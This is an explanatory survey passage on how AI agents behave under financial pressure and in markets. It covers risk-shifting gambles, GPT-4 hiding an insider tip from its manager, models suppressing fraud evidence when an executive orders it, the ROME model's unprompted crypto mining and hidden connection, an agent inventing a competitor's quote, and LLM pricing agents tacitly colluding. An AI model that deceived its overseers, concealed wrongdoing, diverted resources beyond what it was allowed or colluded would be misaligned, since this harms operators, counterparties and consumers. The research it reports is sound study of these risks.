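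Serving the operator's interests is different from maximising the survival score, even if the agent is valuable. Let *V* be the agent's future profit if it stays online. If the agent takes the safe job and closes, the operator keeps $120. If it gambles the whole $100, there is a 30% chance that it pays the bill, has $50 left and goes on to earn *V*, so the gamble is worth 15 + 0.3*V* on average. That is better than closing only if *V* is more than $350. But an operator who expects that much profit could let the agent do the safe job and add the missing $30, which is worth *V* − 30. For any *V* above $150, this beats both closing and gambling. The gamble is therefore never the best choice for an operator with $30 to spare. An operator who has saved the agent's files can also restart it later, so going offline need not be permanent.

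Selection can produce gamblers even if no agent is trying to survive. Suppose a hundred agents are in this position, and half take the safe job and half gamble everything. The next day about 15 are still running, all of them gamblers. An operator who copies the survivors would be copying the worse strategy, because the cautious agents turned $5,000 into $6,000 before they closed, while the gamblers turned $5,000 into about $3,000.

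### Gambling with a creditor's money

Companies can have a reason to gamble even when they are not scored on survival. The owners of a company with limited liability keep whatever is left after it pays its debts, but they do not have to cover a shortfall with their own money. A risky project can therefore benefit the owners at the lenders' expense, even if it is a bad investment overall. Economists call this risk-shifting, and Michael Jensen and William Meckling analysed it in *Theory of the Firm* (1976).

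Suppose, in the same example, that the agent has $100 and owes a supplier $150, and that its owner is not liable for the debt. If the agent takes the safe job, the supplier takes all $120. If it gambles and succeeds, the supplier gets the full $150 and the owner keeps $50. If the gamble fails, neither gets anything.

| Choice | Supplier's average | Owner's average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe job | $120 | $0 | $120 |
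| Gamble | $45 | $15 | $60 |

The gamble gains the owner $15 but costs the supplier $75, so together they lose $60. An agent told to maximise its owner's profit would still take the gamble.

Jensen and Meckling point out that lenders can anticipate this. They charge more interest or write restrictions into the loan, so the owners bear much of the cost. A seller that uses x402 has a simpler protection, because the agent pays before it receives anything. The risk falls on those who lend to an agent, pay it in advance for work, or suffer damage that it cannot afford to put right. A fine larger than the agent's assets has a similar weakness, because the agent cannot pay all of it.

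*CoffeeBench* (2026) simulates a coffee supply chain in which firms trade on credit, so an agent could lose a supplier's money as well as its own. The benchmark also studies misconduct under pressure by giving two competing roasters the same revenue target. A target can have the same effect as the $150 bill. If only reaching the target counts, a firm far below it just before the deadline gains nothing from a safe sale that leaves it short.

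Real companies do not always behave as the theory suggests. In *Risk Shifting versus Risk Management* (2009), Joshua Rauh found that companies with weak credit ratings and poorly funded pension plans tended to keep more of their pension money in safe assets, such as government bonds and cash. One possible reason is that managers who bankrupt a company can lose their jobs and reputations. An AI agent has no career to protect, so the finding is only mildly reassuring. A language model may still have learned to be cautious in training, but experiments are needed to test whether it stays cautious when its money runs low.

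### Claude Coke

*Claude Coke* (Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues, 2026), a position paper from ETH Zurich presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, examines what agents do after a business starts losing money. Hollbeck and colleagues gave agents small businesses to run and told them to make a profit. The work covers 58 runs and about 53,000 decisions across three phases.

The first phase was a supply chain run by AI agents, in which ordinary coordination failures alone could make a business lose money. For example, a shop that doubles its order after one late delivery can leave its supplier with stock that nobody wants. Bankruptcies were common in the simulation.

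The second phase examined which software tools agents would use to recover the losses. Hollbeck and colleagues report that financial pressure can change which tools an agent chooses and how often it uses them. The ways to recover money were often harmful and included activity on the dark web, a part of the internet that requires special software and hosts many illegal markets.

In the third phase, agents that operate a web browser had to decide whether to complete transactions at a simulated checkout, on pages that obscured the illicit context. This tests a different weakness, because an agent may complete an illegal purchase without realising what it is. Better recognition would help that agent, but not one that understands the purchase is illegal and puts money before the law.

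The three phases describe a plausible path from a routine business mistake to a crime, but each step needs its own evidence. A model that runs a business badly may also choose its tools badly, so a link between losses and harmful choices would not prove that losses cause harmful choices. The clearest test would be to give one model the same tools twice, once with a healthy balance and once with mounting losses. If the only quick way to recover the money is illegal, the experiment cannot distinguish a willingness to break the law from a willingness to take risks. Adding a legal gamble with the same chance of success would separate the two.

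The number of decisions also makes the evidence look larger than it is. Decisions within a run are not independent, because one early mistake can affect hundreds of later ones. The number of runs, 58, is a better measure of how much evidence there is.

In December 2026, Hollbeck and colleagues repeated the experiments with 16 newer models. Two of these were "abliterated", meaning that someone had altered them to remove their tendency to refuse harmful requests. If a normal model rejects an illicit option that its abliterated version accepts, then its tendency to refuse is what stops it, and an operator who can modify the model can remove that protection.

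### Failures that are not gambles

Some agents get into financial trouble through incompetence, and their later conduct can be mistaken for desperation. *Business Arena* (2026), a simulated marketplace, fines agents that trade without the required approvals. MiniMax M2.5 averaged 22.7 violations and $51,750 in fines, and DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 17.4 violations and $39,650 in fines, about $2,280 per violation for both. Because violations directly caused losses in this simulation, a correlation between the two would not show that losing money drove agents to break the rules.

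Stronger models broke fewer of these rules. Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 had no penalised violations, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash had very few. However, Fable 5 did invent a competitor's quote in Vending-Bench 2, where a false quote could win a discount at little risk, whereas an unapproved trade in *Business Arena* leads to a large fine. This difference fits Andon Labs' suggestion that Fable 5 avoids the misconduct that is easiest to detect, but an agent may also find it easier to follow an explicit approval procedure than to be honest throughout a negotiation.

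An agent can also overdraw its account while it has money elsewhere. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), which has agents run an online business for a simulated year, compares how many days each agent was overdrawn with how much money it left idle in its wallet. An agent that goes bankrupt with money in its wallet still has options, so its failure is little evidence of how agents behave when they have none. The agents also lost money to fraud, and the median model placed orders with 22% of the fraudulent suppliers it contacted.

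An agent's beliefs can drift far from its actual finances. In an early run from the original *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), an agent decided that its business had closed. When the simulation kept charging the usual $2 a day, the agent reported the charges to the FBI as an "automated cyber financial crime". By its own count it had lost $24 and still had $476, enough to pay the fee for another 238 days. Prompted to continue, it eventually replied that the business was "deceased". Selling more drinks would have earned a better survival score. The agent's behaviour was a breakdown in reasoning, not a calculated risk, and a larger balance would not have prevented it.

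### The trader that hid an insider tip

In the best-known early experiment on pressure and deception, Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn had OpenAI's GPT-4 trade stocks for an imaginary firm. They worked at Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception, and described the experiment in *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure* (2023). The firm was doing badly, and the model's manager wanted better results. The model then received a tip about a merger that had not been announced. It had been told that management disapproved of insider trading, which means trading on important information that the public does not have.

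GPT-4 usually made the trade. It then usually hid the tip from its manager and gave another reason for the purchase, such as its own market analysis. Nobody had told it to break the law or lie. It did so less often when the researchers reduced the pressure, which suggests that the firm's troubles contributed to GPT-4's behaviour.

This was not quite risk-shifting, because GPT-4 was under pressure from a manager and did not have to earn its own running costs. The trade also differed from the $100 gamble, which loses money on average. A trade based on a genuine tip is likely to make money, and the main risk is getting caught. Concealment lowers that risk, so an agent that makes the trade also has a reason to conceal what it did.

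GPT-4 is now a historical model, and newer ones vary widely in a related test. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) put models in charge of a company's records and had a simulated chief executive tell them to suppress evidence of fraud and violence. Each model faced the situation ten times:

| Model | Response |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 | Always refused |
| OpenAI's o3 | Refused |
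| Grok 4 | Complied half the time |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Complied half the time |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | Refused only once |
| GPT-4.1 | Suppressed the evidence |
| GLM 4.7 | Always complied |

GPT-4.1 recognised signs of fraud, violence and human distress in its reasoning before it suppressed the evidence in the company's interest, so it did not act out of ignorance. o3 behaved in the opposite way, although OpenAI made both models.

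An executive ordered the cover-up in this test, whereas GPT-4 acted on its own initiative in the insider-trading experiment. The test therefore shows how far models will obey a criminal instruction, but it doesn't show whether losses would lead them to commit a crime unprompted. It does suggest that agents may hide fraud even when their firm is not in financial trouble, and Opus 5.5's lies in the first week of a vending-machine run also suggest this.

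### The ROME mining case

In one widely reported incident, an agent appeared to look for money without being asked. An Alibaba-affiliated team was training ROME, a model built to write software and do other tasks with tools. The team's report, *Let It Flow* (2025), describes how Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers. Some of it looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers do calculations for a blockchain in return for newly issued coins.

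The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside attack. But the alerts kept recurring at times when the model was using tools and running code, and the team found from the logs that the model had caused the traffic. It had diverted some of the graphics processors provided for training to mining cryptocurrency, and had opened a hidden connection to an outside computer. It did both without being prompted, and neither was necessary for its assigned tasks. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* reports that the team responded by tightening the model's restrictions and improving its training.

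The team's account gives little support to the idea that ROME mined cryptocurrency to pay for its own survival. The team reports no wallet that ROME controlled, no bill it had to pay and no threat to shut it down, and quotes no reasoning in which the model planned to use the coins. Alibaba's servers were already supplying its computing for free, and mining took computing away from its training, which would not obviously help it survive.

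The team calls the mining and the hidden connection "instrumental side effects" of training. The phrase is confusing because an instrumental action helps to achieve a goal, and the team also says that these actions were unnecessary for the task. During reinforcement learning, a model tries many sequences of actions, and some may be copied from code it has seen before. Code for mining cryptocurrency is easy to find online, so a model could start a miner without any plan for the proceeds, though the incident would still be a serious security failure.

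Reports about other agents also describe them as trying to survive, without showing that a lack of money caused their behaviour. A Live Science article about a simulation called Emergence World is headlined *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* (2026), but the AI company that built the simulation, Emergence, attributes the crimes to the time the agents had to develop distinct personalities and behaviours. The agents ran for weeks or months, so a long run could change their conduct even if none of them was short of money.

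Better evidence of a survival motive would connect unauthorised mining to the agent's finances. Researchers could give an agent a wallet and a hosting bill, vary the balance, and see whether it mined more often when the balance was low. The evidence would be stronger still if the agent sent the coins to its own wallet and used them to pay the bill.

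## Keeping prices high without an agreement

Sellers may keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement, which economists call tacit collusion. Each expects that if it undercuts a rival today, the rival may cut its own price tomorrow, and both will then earn less. An agent with a secure future has more future profit to lose than one that may go offline tomorrow, so it may compete less aggressively. In explicit collusion, sellers do agree, as the vending-machine agents did when they arranged cartels by email.

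### When undercutting does not pay

Suppose two sellers each earn $15 a day if both charge a high price, and $10 a day if both charge the competitive price, at which neither could gain by changing its price alone. If one seller undercuts the high price, it earns $22 that day, but its rival charges the competitive price every day after that.

Let δ be the weight on future profit, so that a dollar tomorrow is worth δ dollars today. Over a single day interest hardly matters, so for an agent δ is mainly the chance that it will still be in business tomorrow. The two choices are worth:

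keep the high price: 15 + 15δ + 15δ² + … = 15 / (1 − δ)

undercut: 22 + 10δ + 10δ² + … = 22 + 10δ / (1 − δ)

Multiplying both by (1 − δ) shows that keeping the high price is at least as good if 15 ≥ 22 − 12δ, which means that δ must be at least 7/12, or about 0.58. In general:

δ ≥ (deviation profit − collusive profit) / (deviation profit − competitive profit)

The top line shows the $7 that a seller gains in one day by undercutting. The bottom line shows that gain minus the $5 a day the seller loses afterwards.

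Sellers who meet the condition can sustain a high price, but they won't necessarily reach one. Charging the competitive price every day is stable too, however patient the sellers are. Human cartels meet partly to settle on one of the many possible prices, and it is not obvious that software could settle on one without communicating.

Fast price monitoring makes the condition easier to meet. If the rival needs *k* days to notice the cut, the undercutter earns $22 a day until then, and the condition becomes δ^*k* ≥ 7/12. With a δ of 0.95, the high price can be sustained if the rival reacts within ten days, but not if it takes eleven. If the rival's program checks prices every five minutes, the undercutter makes about two cents of extra profit before the price war starts.

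Rivals can also miss price cuts, for example when sellers give secret discounts. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives the threshold for a rival that detects a price cut only with some probability. In our example, the threshold rises from 0.58 to 0.74 if the rival detects half of all cuts, and to 0.875 if it detects one in five.

### Programs that learned to punish price cuts

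Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple learning programs would find the high price by themselves. Their simulated sellers used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning. Each program keeps a table that estimates how much every possible price will earn, now and later, after every pair of prices the two sellers might have charged in the previous round. With 15 possible prices there are 225 pairs and 3,375 estimates. After each round the program updates one estimate:

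new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + δ × best estimate for the next round)

The learning rate, α, determines how quickly new results replace old ones. The discount factor, δ, was 0.95. The programs chose prices at random at first, then more and more often chose the price with the highest estimate. They could not communicate, and nobody had told them to collude or told them how customers would respond to prices.

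Across a wide range of settings, the programs ended up with 70% to 90% of the extra profit that a monopoly would make over competing sellers. To find out why neither undercut the other, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to lower its price for a single round. The second program then cut its price too, and in most cases prices were back to their old level after five to seven rounds. For example, if both had been charging 1.78, the second program dropped its price to about 1.54, whether the forced cut was large or small. This punishment is much milder than the permanent one in our derivation, but it made the forced cut unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

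The programs also responded to δ roughly as the theory predicts. With permanent punishment, the threshold for δ in this market is about 0.4. When Calvano and colleagues lowered δ to 0.35, the programs' share of the extra monopoly profit fell from over 80% to 16%. Adding sellers had less effect than one might expect. Three programs still obtained 64% of the extra profit, and four obtained 56%.

The most practical objection is that Q-learning is slow. In a typical setting, the programs' strategies took about 850,000 rounds to stabilise, or eight years at one round every five minutes. Prices began to rise well before that, and a company could train its program in a simulation first. However, most of what a program learns applies only to the partner it trained with. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new partners, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then recovered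 most of the way in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

Other critics suspect that the high prices are a mistake, because a program that tries low prices too rarely may never discover that undercutting pays. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) reviews this debate and cites Abada and Lambin (2023) and den Boer and colleagues (2022), who showed that too little exploration can produce prices that look collusive. If the high prices are a mistake, a competitor with better software could take advantage of it, whereas a credible threat would deter that competitor from undercutting.

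Calvano and colleagues have good evidence that the high prices in their simulations did not come from programs failing to learn to compete. Programs without any memory of past prices, which therefore cannot punish a rival for cutting prices, priced close to the competitive level. In the main experiment, about half of the sessions ended with each program making the best possible response to the other, and the average loss from imperfect responses was only 0.2%. This evidence does not rule out a failure to learn in other algorithms. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) reports findings that even simple pricing algorithms can make goods more expensive.

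### German petrol stations

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence from a real market, petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. The researchers did not know which stations had adopted the software, so they looked for lasting breaks in each station's pricing patterns. Most of the breaks came at about the time the software spread. A station might also buy software because its local market is changing, which would distort a simple comparison, so the researchers used adoption decisions at the brand's headquarters to predict which stations would adopt.

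In a 2021 version of the study, Assad and colleagues report that margins (the gap between a station's price and its costs) rose only at stations with local competitors. In an early working paper, Assad puts that increase at 9%. In markets with two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted the software, but rose by 28% if both did.

Better forecasting alone can hardly explain this pattern, since a station without competitors should also profit from predicting demand. The pattern fits tacit collusion well, but it is impossible to tell from prices alone how the stations came to charge more. For instance, if both used the same supplier's software, one program may have been setting both prices. The study also provides little evidence about how long the process takes for a language model, because a language model does not have to learn about markets from scratch.

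### Language models and the wording of a prompt

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two copies of GPT-4 in the same kind of market for 300 rounds. Each agent saw both sellers' past prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for itself. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit. The instructions did not mention collusion or retaliation, or that the competitor was a computer program.

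Fish and colleagues tried two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs each. One told the agent not to take actions that "undermine profitability". The other reminded it that charging less than a competitor usually sells more. The competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price 1.92. Prices averaged 1.69 with the reminder. They were substantially higher without it, and profits came close to those of a monopoly. Agents without the reminder also answered, in all 20 trials, that a lower price would sell more, so the reminder gave them no new information. A shop owner choosing between the two versions would have no reason to think the choice affected collusion.

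The agents' notes offer a partial explanation. Agents whose instructions led to higher prices wrote more often about avoiding price wars. To test whether such notes affected prices, Fish and colleagues went back to earlier rounds, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and had the agent set its price again. Prices rose by 0.039 on average, about 5% of a monopoly's markup. A sentence about undercutting lowered them by 0.038.

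The agents retaliated, but mildly. Under the instructions that led to higher prices, they responded to a competitor's price cut of 0.10 by lowering their own price by only about 0.01 on average in the next round. Suppose one seller lowered its price from 1.92 to 1.62 and kept it there. At the response rates that Fish and colleagues estimated, its rival would eventually come down to about 1.86, and the undercutter would earn about 39 per round instead of 34. The estimate mostly reflects small price changes, and a large cut might provoke a stronger reaction. Still, it suggests that the agents kept prices high more because they expected a price war than because their rivals would have started one.

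The problem persists with newer models. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the instructions that had led to higher prices. Prices averaged 1.79, and profits were 43% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. They had earlier told GPT-4 that early profit is better than late profit, which in theory should encourage undercutting. Prices fell only from 1.689 to 1.685, and the agents wrote about price wars more often than before.

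### Markets with different agents

Calvano and colleagues had wondered whether collusion depends on the sellers using the same kind of program. Keppo and colleagues tested this with agents based on a small open model from DeepSeek. The prompt gave each agent a numerical weight on future profit, 0.95 for a patient agent and 0 for an impatient one. They ran each combination ten times:

| Sellers | Average price | Above 1.47 |
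|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 1.80 | 22% |
| Two impatient agents | 1.47 | 0% |
| One patient, one impatient | 1.62 | 10% |
| Only one can see the other's past prices | 1.58 | 7% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 1.78 | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 2.00 | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 1.63 | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 1.51 | 3% |

Differences in patience and information weakened collusion, as the theory predicts. In theory, one fully impatient seller should have ended it altogether, but prices stayed 10% too high. A patient agent paired with a Q-learning program did not settle on a stable high price within 1,000 rounds.

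The figures for larger groups understate the problem because they are measured against 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, and competition among more sellers should push the price lower. Lee calculates a competitive price of 1.33 for four sellers in the same model market, so the four agents charged about 23% too much. The same formula gives about 1.31 for five sellers, so the five agents charged 15% too much.

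Lee mixed models from different companies, using the cheapest version of each with as little reasoning as the settings allowed. Four sellers competed for 200 rounds, with 20 runs for each combination. When all four used Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, they obtained 79% of the extra monopoly profit, compared with 72% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 24% for DeepSeek's model. Sellers using OpenAI's GPT-5 nano earned less than competing sellers would have, but their average price of 2.62 was well above even the monopoly price of 2.05.

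Two Claude and two Gemini sellers obtained 92% of the extra profit, more than either model obtained alone, while one Claude and one Gemini seller obtained only 2%. Neither result remains statistically significant after correction for the number of combinations Lee tested. Overall, mixed markets were about as collusive as uniform ones. Variety among suppliers therefore protects against collusion less reliably than the results of Keppo and colleagues might suggest.

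Lee's data again give reason to suspect that some high prices are mistakes. Every Gemini agent opened at exactly 3.00, and in 4 of the 20 all-Gemini runs the price stayed there. At that price each seller earned less than half of what it would have earned under competition, yet the agents described it in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium. After round 30, Gemini agents lowered their price in response to a new undercut only 22% of the time, and Claude agents 18%. A market like this looks collusive until a seller undercuts the others, and that seller would do well. In Lee's mixed markets, the DeepSeek agents charged less and earned more than the Claude and Gemini agents.

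Telling the agents not to collude has had mixed results in tests. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini responded to such an instruction. In *Institutional AI* (2026), the agents chose how much to produce instead of what to charge. Lee reports that in that study, a ban in the prompt did not reduce collusion, but an outside enforcement mechanism did.

### Traders who hold back

Buyers, like sellers, can collude. In another experiment by Fish and colleagues, two GPT-4 agents repeatedly bid for an item that was worth the same to both. The average profit was 11.5% of the item's value when the instructions mentioned that low bids bring higher profits, and 0.6% when the instructions mentioned that high bids win more auctions.

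In financial markets, colluding traders would place smaller orders. Suppose two traders know that a share priced at $90 is worth $100. Each share they buy raises the price by $1, and both pay the final price for everything they buy. If they compete, each buys 3⅓ shares and earns $11.11, and the price rises to $96.67. If each buys only 2.5 shares, both earn $12.50 and the price stops at $95. One trader could earn $14.06 by buying 3.75 shares while the other still buys 2.5. With these profits, the formula from the beginning of this section gives a threshold of about 0.53. Other investors lose out when the traders collude, because the price reflects only half of what the two traders know, instead of two thirds.

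Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market in which trading programs have private information. Yang (2025), who discussed the paper at a workshop, explains that the programs used Q-learning in a repeated version of Kyle's 1985 model, a standard model of how informed trading moves prices. The programs earned more than they would have by competing, without any agreement, communication or intent, and prices became less informative. Fair Observer describes two ways the programs reached these profits, a "price-trigger mechanism" and "homogenized learning biases".

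The first route is a threat of punishment. The programs cannot see each other's orders, but an unusually large price movement suggests that one of them has traded too heavily. The others respond by trading heavily themselves, which eliminates the extra profit for a while. This works best when few other people are trading for unrelated reasons, because their orders also move the price and make it harder to tell whether a program has cheated.

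The second route is a shared learning error. Suppose a large order is equally likely to earn $4 or $24, an average of $14, while a small one earns $12.50 on average. A program whose first large order earns $4 may stop placing them, so it never corrects its low estimate. If the first one earns $24, the program places more and corrects its estimate. Only the pessimistic error lasts, and a later run of bad luck can still make the program stop placing large orders. Programs that learn in the same way all become too cautious, and each one's caution increases the profits of the others.

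In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Aaron Brown (2025) objects to calling any of this collusion. He asks how there can be secret agreements without agreements, or wrongdoing without intent. His objection is strongest for the second route, because a shared learning error doesn't meet Calvano and colleagues' definition of collusion either. They reserve the word for high prices that sellers sustain by rewarding cooperation and punishing deviation. Investors still trade at less accurate prices, whatever the behaviour is called.

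The distinction affects what would end the problem. Competition might correct a shared error, because a better program that kept placing large orders could take the profits that the cautious ones leave behind. It would not end a working threat, because the other programs would punish the newcomer too. Slow learning is less of an obstacle in finance than in shops. At one trade per second, 850,000 rounds take less than ten days, although a real market may change within that time. It is uncertain how much of this happens in real markets, where trading firms use many different systems.

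### Why competition law has trouble with this

High prices are not illegal in themselves. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade, and two sellers that only watch and respond to each other have not made one. Calvano and colleagues give two reasons for this leniency. Experts have thought tacit collusion between people very hard to achieve, and a suitable remedy is hard to devise. A court can order cartel members to stop meeting, but it cannot sensibly order a seller to ignore how its rivals will react. Pricing agents weaken the first reason but not the second.

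US federal enforcers are applying existing law to new software, with a focus on shared data. According to Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026), Daniel Glad, a senior criminal enforcement official at the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, said in a September speech that companies should know what data go into their pricing tools, where the results go, and whether the tools pool competitors' non-public information.

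In July 2026, a federal appeals court revived a private lawsuit against competing hotels in Atlantic City, *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment*. According to the complaint, the hotels gave current, non-public prices and occupancy figures to a common pricing platform, understood that their competitors were doing the same, and followed its recommendations very often. The court found these allegations sufficient to state a claim but did not decide whether they are true. In a criminal case, the government would have to prove an agreement beyond reasonable doubt. The Justice Department has also reached a proposed settlement with another large landlord in its case against RealPage, a company whose software recommends rents. Keppo and colleagues describe that case as one about information-sharing, and their results give the case some support, since prices fell when one agent lost access to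 its rival's price history.

None of this clearly covers two agents that set prices separately and see only each other's public prices, as in the experiments by Fish and colleagues. The operators may not know that their agents are keeping prices high. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it answered that it would not.

EU law has a similar gap. Article 101 of the EU treaty covers agreements and "concerted practices", a looser form of deliberate coordination. Article 102 forbids the abuse of a dominant position, which several companies can hold together. *Article 102 Now Counts the Pricing Algorithm* (2026), by the AI-assisted editorial staff of The Culled Criterion, reports that the European Commission adopted guidelines on 3 September under which shared pricing algorithms can support a finding of collective dominance. But a dominant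 position is not illegal unless companies abuse it, and these guidelines concern abuses that shut out competitors, whereas keeping prices high may attract new ones.

Unlike older software, language models leave written notes that could show what they were planning. Lee's Claude and Gemini agents used "collude" or "collusion" in more than a fifth of their notes to themselves, but a private note is not an agreement with a competitor. The absence of these words does not prove much either, because the GPT agents used them in only 0.1% of their notes while often charging more than a monopoly would. Lee also warns that the reasons a model states may not be the ones that produced its price.

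A rule against leading prices upwards could penalise a company that benefits less from high prices than its rivals do. In Lee's mixed markets, the Gemini agents did the most to keep prices high but earned less than the Claude and DeepSeek agents, which charged slightly less and won more customers.

Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could obtain a suspect's pricing program and test it in a simulated copy of its market, which is impossible with a human manager. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) notes that for a language model, regulators may also need to examine the agent's instructions, its written reasoning and how it responds to different market histories. The test would have to include the agent's competitors too, because a Claude model obtained 79% of the extra monopoly profit when competing with copies of itself, while a four-model market that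 included the same model obtained almost none.

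## Front-running and theft on public blockchains

Pricing agents respond to prices their rivals have already charged. On some public blockchains, traders can also see pending orders and pay to have their own go first.

### Who decides which trade comes first

A blockchain processes transactions in groups called blocks. On Ethereum, a leading blockchain for smart contracts, a new transaction traditionally spreads from computer to computer and waits in a public queue, the mempool, until someone puts it in a block. Anyone who runs Ethereum's software can read the queue. Whoever makes a block chooses its transactions and their order.

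In Ethereum's early years, these people were miners, who competed for the job using computing power. The network now picks a validator for each block, and most validators sell the right to order its transactions. *Sandwiched and Silent* (Mancino and Rezzoli, 2025) explains that companies called builders assemble candidate blocks and bid to have them accepted. The validator typically takes the most profitable bid. Traders who want a particular position in the block pay the builder, who can then bid more.

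Mancino and Sevim (2026), in *SoK*, distinguish two ways to profit from a trade's place in the transaction order. A front-runner sees a pending trade and gets its own trade in first. A back-runner trades immediately after another trade to profit from the price change it causes. A sandwich attack does both to the same victim. Mancino and Sevim trace the first warning to August 2014, a year before Ethereum launched, when a trader using the name pmcgoohan described such attacks on Reddit. Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's co-founder, acknowledged the concern in a reply.

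### What a sandwich attack earns

Suppose a smart contract holds a pool of 100 coins and $10,000, and charges no fees. It sets its price by keeping the number of coins multiplied by the number of dollars constant, at 1,000,000. A buyer who spends $1,000 raises the dollars to 11,000, so the coins must fall to 90.91, and the buyer receives 9.09 coins. If a front-runner sees the order and spends $1,000 first, the trades go as follows:

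| Trade | Pool afterwards | Trader receives |
|---|---|---|
| Front-runner spends $1,000 | 90.91 coins, $11,000 | 9.09 coins |
| Buyer spends $1,000 | 83.33 coins, $12,000 | 7.58 coins |
| Front-runner sells 9.09 coins | 92.42 coins, $10,820 | $1,180 |

The front-runner makes about $180 and takes almost no risk if it controls the order of all three trades. The buyer gets 1.52 fewer coins for the same money.

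Fees protect small trades. If the pool charged 0.3% per trade, a front-runner would lose money by attacking a purchase of less than about $30. A buyer can also require at least 9 coins for the purchase to go through. The front-runner could then spend only about $53 before the purchase failed, and its profit would drop to about $11. But with such a tight limit, an ordinary price movement could also make the purchase fail.

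### Bots that bid against each other

If several bots see the same opportunity, they compete to be first. For *Flash Boys 2.0*, Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues (2019) recorded this competition for nine months, using up to six computers on Ethereum's network. They concentrated on arbitrage, which means buying a coin at one price and selling it at a higher one, and counted only transactions that made both trades at once and could not lose on either. They found that bots had taken at least $6 million this way.

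In November 2018, somebody offered to buy an obscure coin at ten times its market price, apparently by mistake. Two bots competed to take the offer by repeatedly resubmitting their transactions with higher fees. They made 42 and 43 bids in under 14 seconds, though a miner had determined the winner after about five seconds. The winner paid a fee of about $5 and kept about $262. The loser paid about $1.50 because the miner included its failed transaction in the block.

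These bots were ordinary programs, much simpler than today's AI agents, but they held money and competed for more of it. They did what their owners wanted, but the people who designed and used the exchanges didn't welcome it. Some users left public comments begging a bot to return money they had lost through typing errors. One gave the excuse that they were a single parent in a job they hated.

Over time, competition made the bots react faster and use less computation per trade, and some that failed to update their strategies disappeared. Most of the profitable bots arrived shortly after Daian and colleagues described the opportunity in a blog post in August 2017, so even a warning can attract competitors.

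The bots also increasingly raised their bids by 12.5%, the smallest increase that the most common Ethereum software would pass on. Daian and colleagues interpret this as a move towards cooperation. In their model, two bots take turns making the smallest possible raise, and each threatens to bid away the entire profit if the other breaks the pattern, which would be tacit collusion at the miners' expense. The evidence is suggestive at best, because a bot that only wanted to outbid its rival as cheaply as possible would also make small raises.

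The profits could threaten the blockchain itself. If past blocks contain enough profitable trades, a miner may earn more by rewriting those blocks than by adding a new one. Daian and colleagues calculated that this was already a realistic danger in 2019.

### The scale in 2026

Many traders now avoid the public queue by sending their orders privately to builders. Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues (2026), in *No Place to Hide*, report that the public share of exchange trades on Ethereum fell from 60% in mid-2023 to under 20% by mid-2026. Other blockchains have no public queue, or process trades in order of arrival. Heimbach and colleagues searched six blockchains for sandwich attacks on trades with some such protection, from July 2023 to June 2026:

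| Blockchain | Attacks | Bots | Profit before fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solana | 28.0 million | 8,631 | $383.4 million |
| Tron | 38,567 | 12 | $901,069 |
| Ethereum (private orders) | 30,607 | 7 | $622,358 |
| Base | 1,889 | 4 | $3,031 |
| Arbitrum and Monad | 0 | 0 | $0 |

The Solana total averages about $10.7 million a month, while Hodge's highest estimate of what agents spend through x402 is about $120,000 a month. On Ethereum, all seven bots appear to belong to one owner, and fees took 59% of their profit. The Ethereum figure leaves out attacks on trades in the public queue.

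Sandwich attacks are hard to count because a busy trading bot will sometimes buy before a stranger's purchase and sell after it by coincidence. *How to Serve Your Sandwich?* (2026) examined several rollups, which are cheaper blockchains built on top of Ethereum, and concluded that most such patterns there were not real attacks. Heimbach and colleagues therefore counted only bots that had made at least 100 sandwiches, mostly profitable ones, and whose sandwiches made up a substantial part of their trading.

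Measures against the Solana attacks reduced their number but also moved them elsewhere. The attacks peaked at about 125,000 a day in early 2024, just before the company Jito closed a temporary public queue. At first, a few validators accounted for a disproportionate share of them. After several rounds of action against these validators, attacks fell to about 20,700 a day, and the victims were increasingly users of particular trading applications.

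None of these counts distinguishes AI agents from ordinary scripts. A sandwich attack depends much more on fast arithmetic than on language, so AI agents that trade probably matter more here as victims than as attackers.

### Why a trading agent cannot guarantee both fairness and profit

*The CoinAlg Bind* (Fábrega, Austgen and colleagues, 2026) studies collective investment algorithms, or CoinAlgs, such as ai16z, in which a group of investors share one automated trading strategy. It proves that a CoinAlg cannot ensure economic fairness to its investors without losing profit to arbitrage. Private orders do not solve this problem for an agent that invests for many people.

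The algorithm is unfair, in the narrow sense used here, if an insider who can predict its trades perfectly can make significantly more money than any outsider who has only public information. Each may trade just before and just after the algorithm does.

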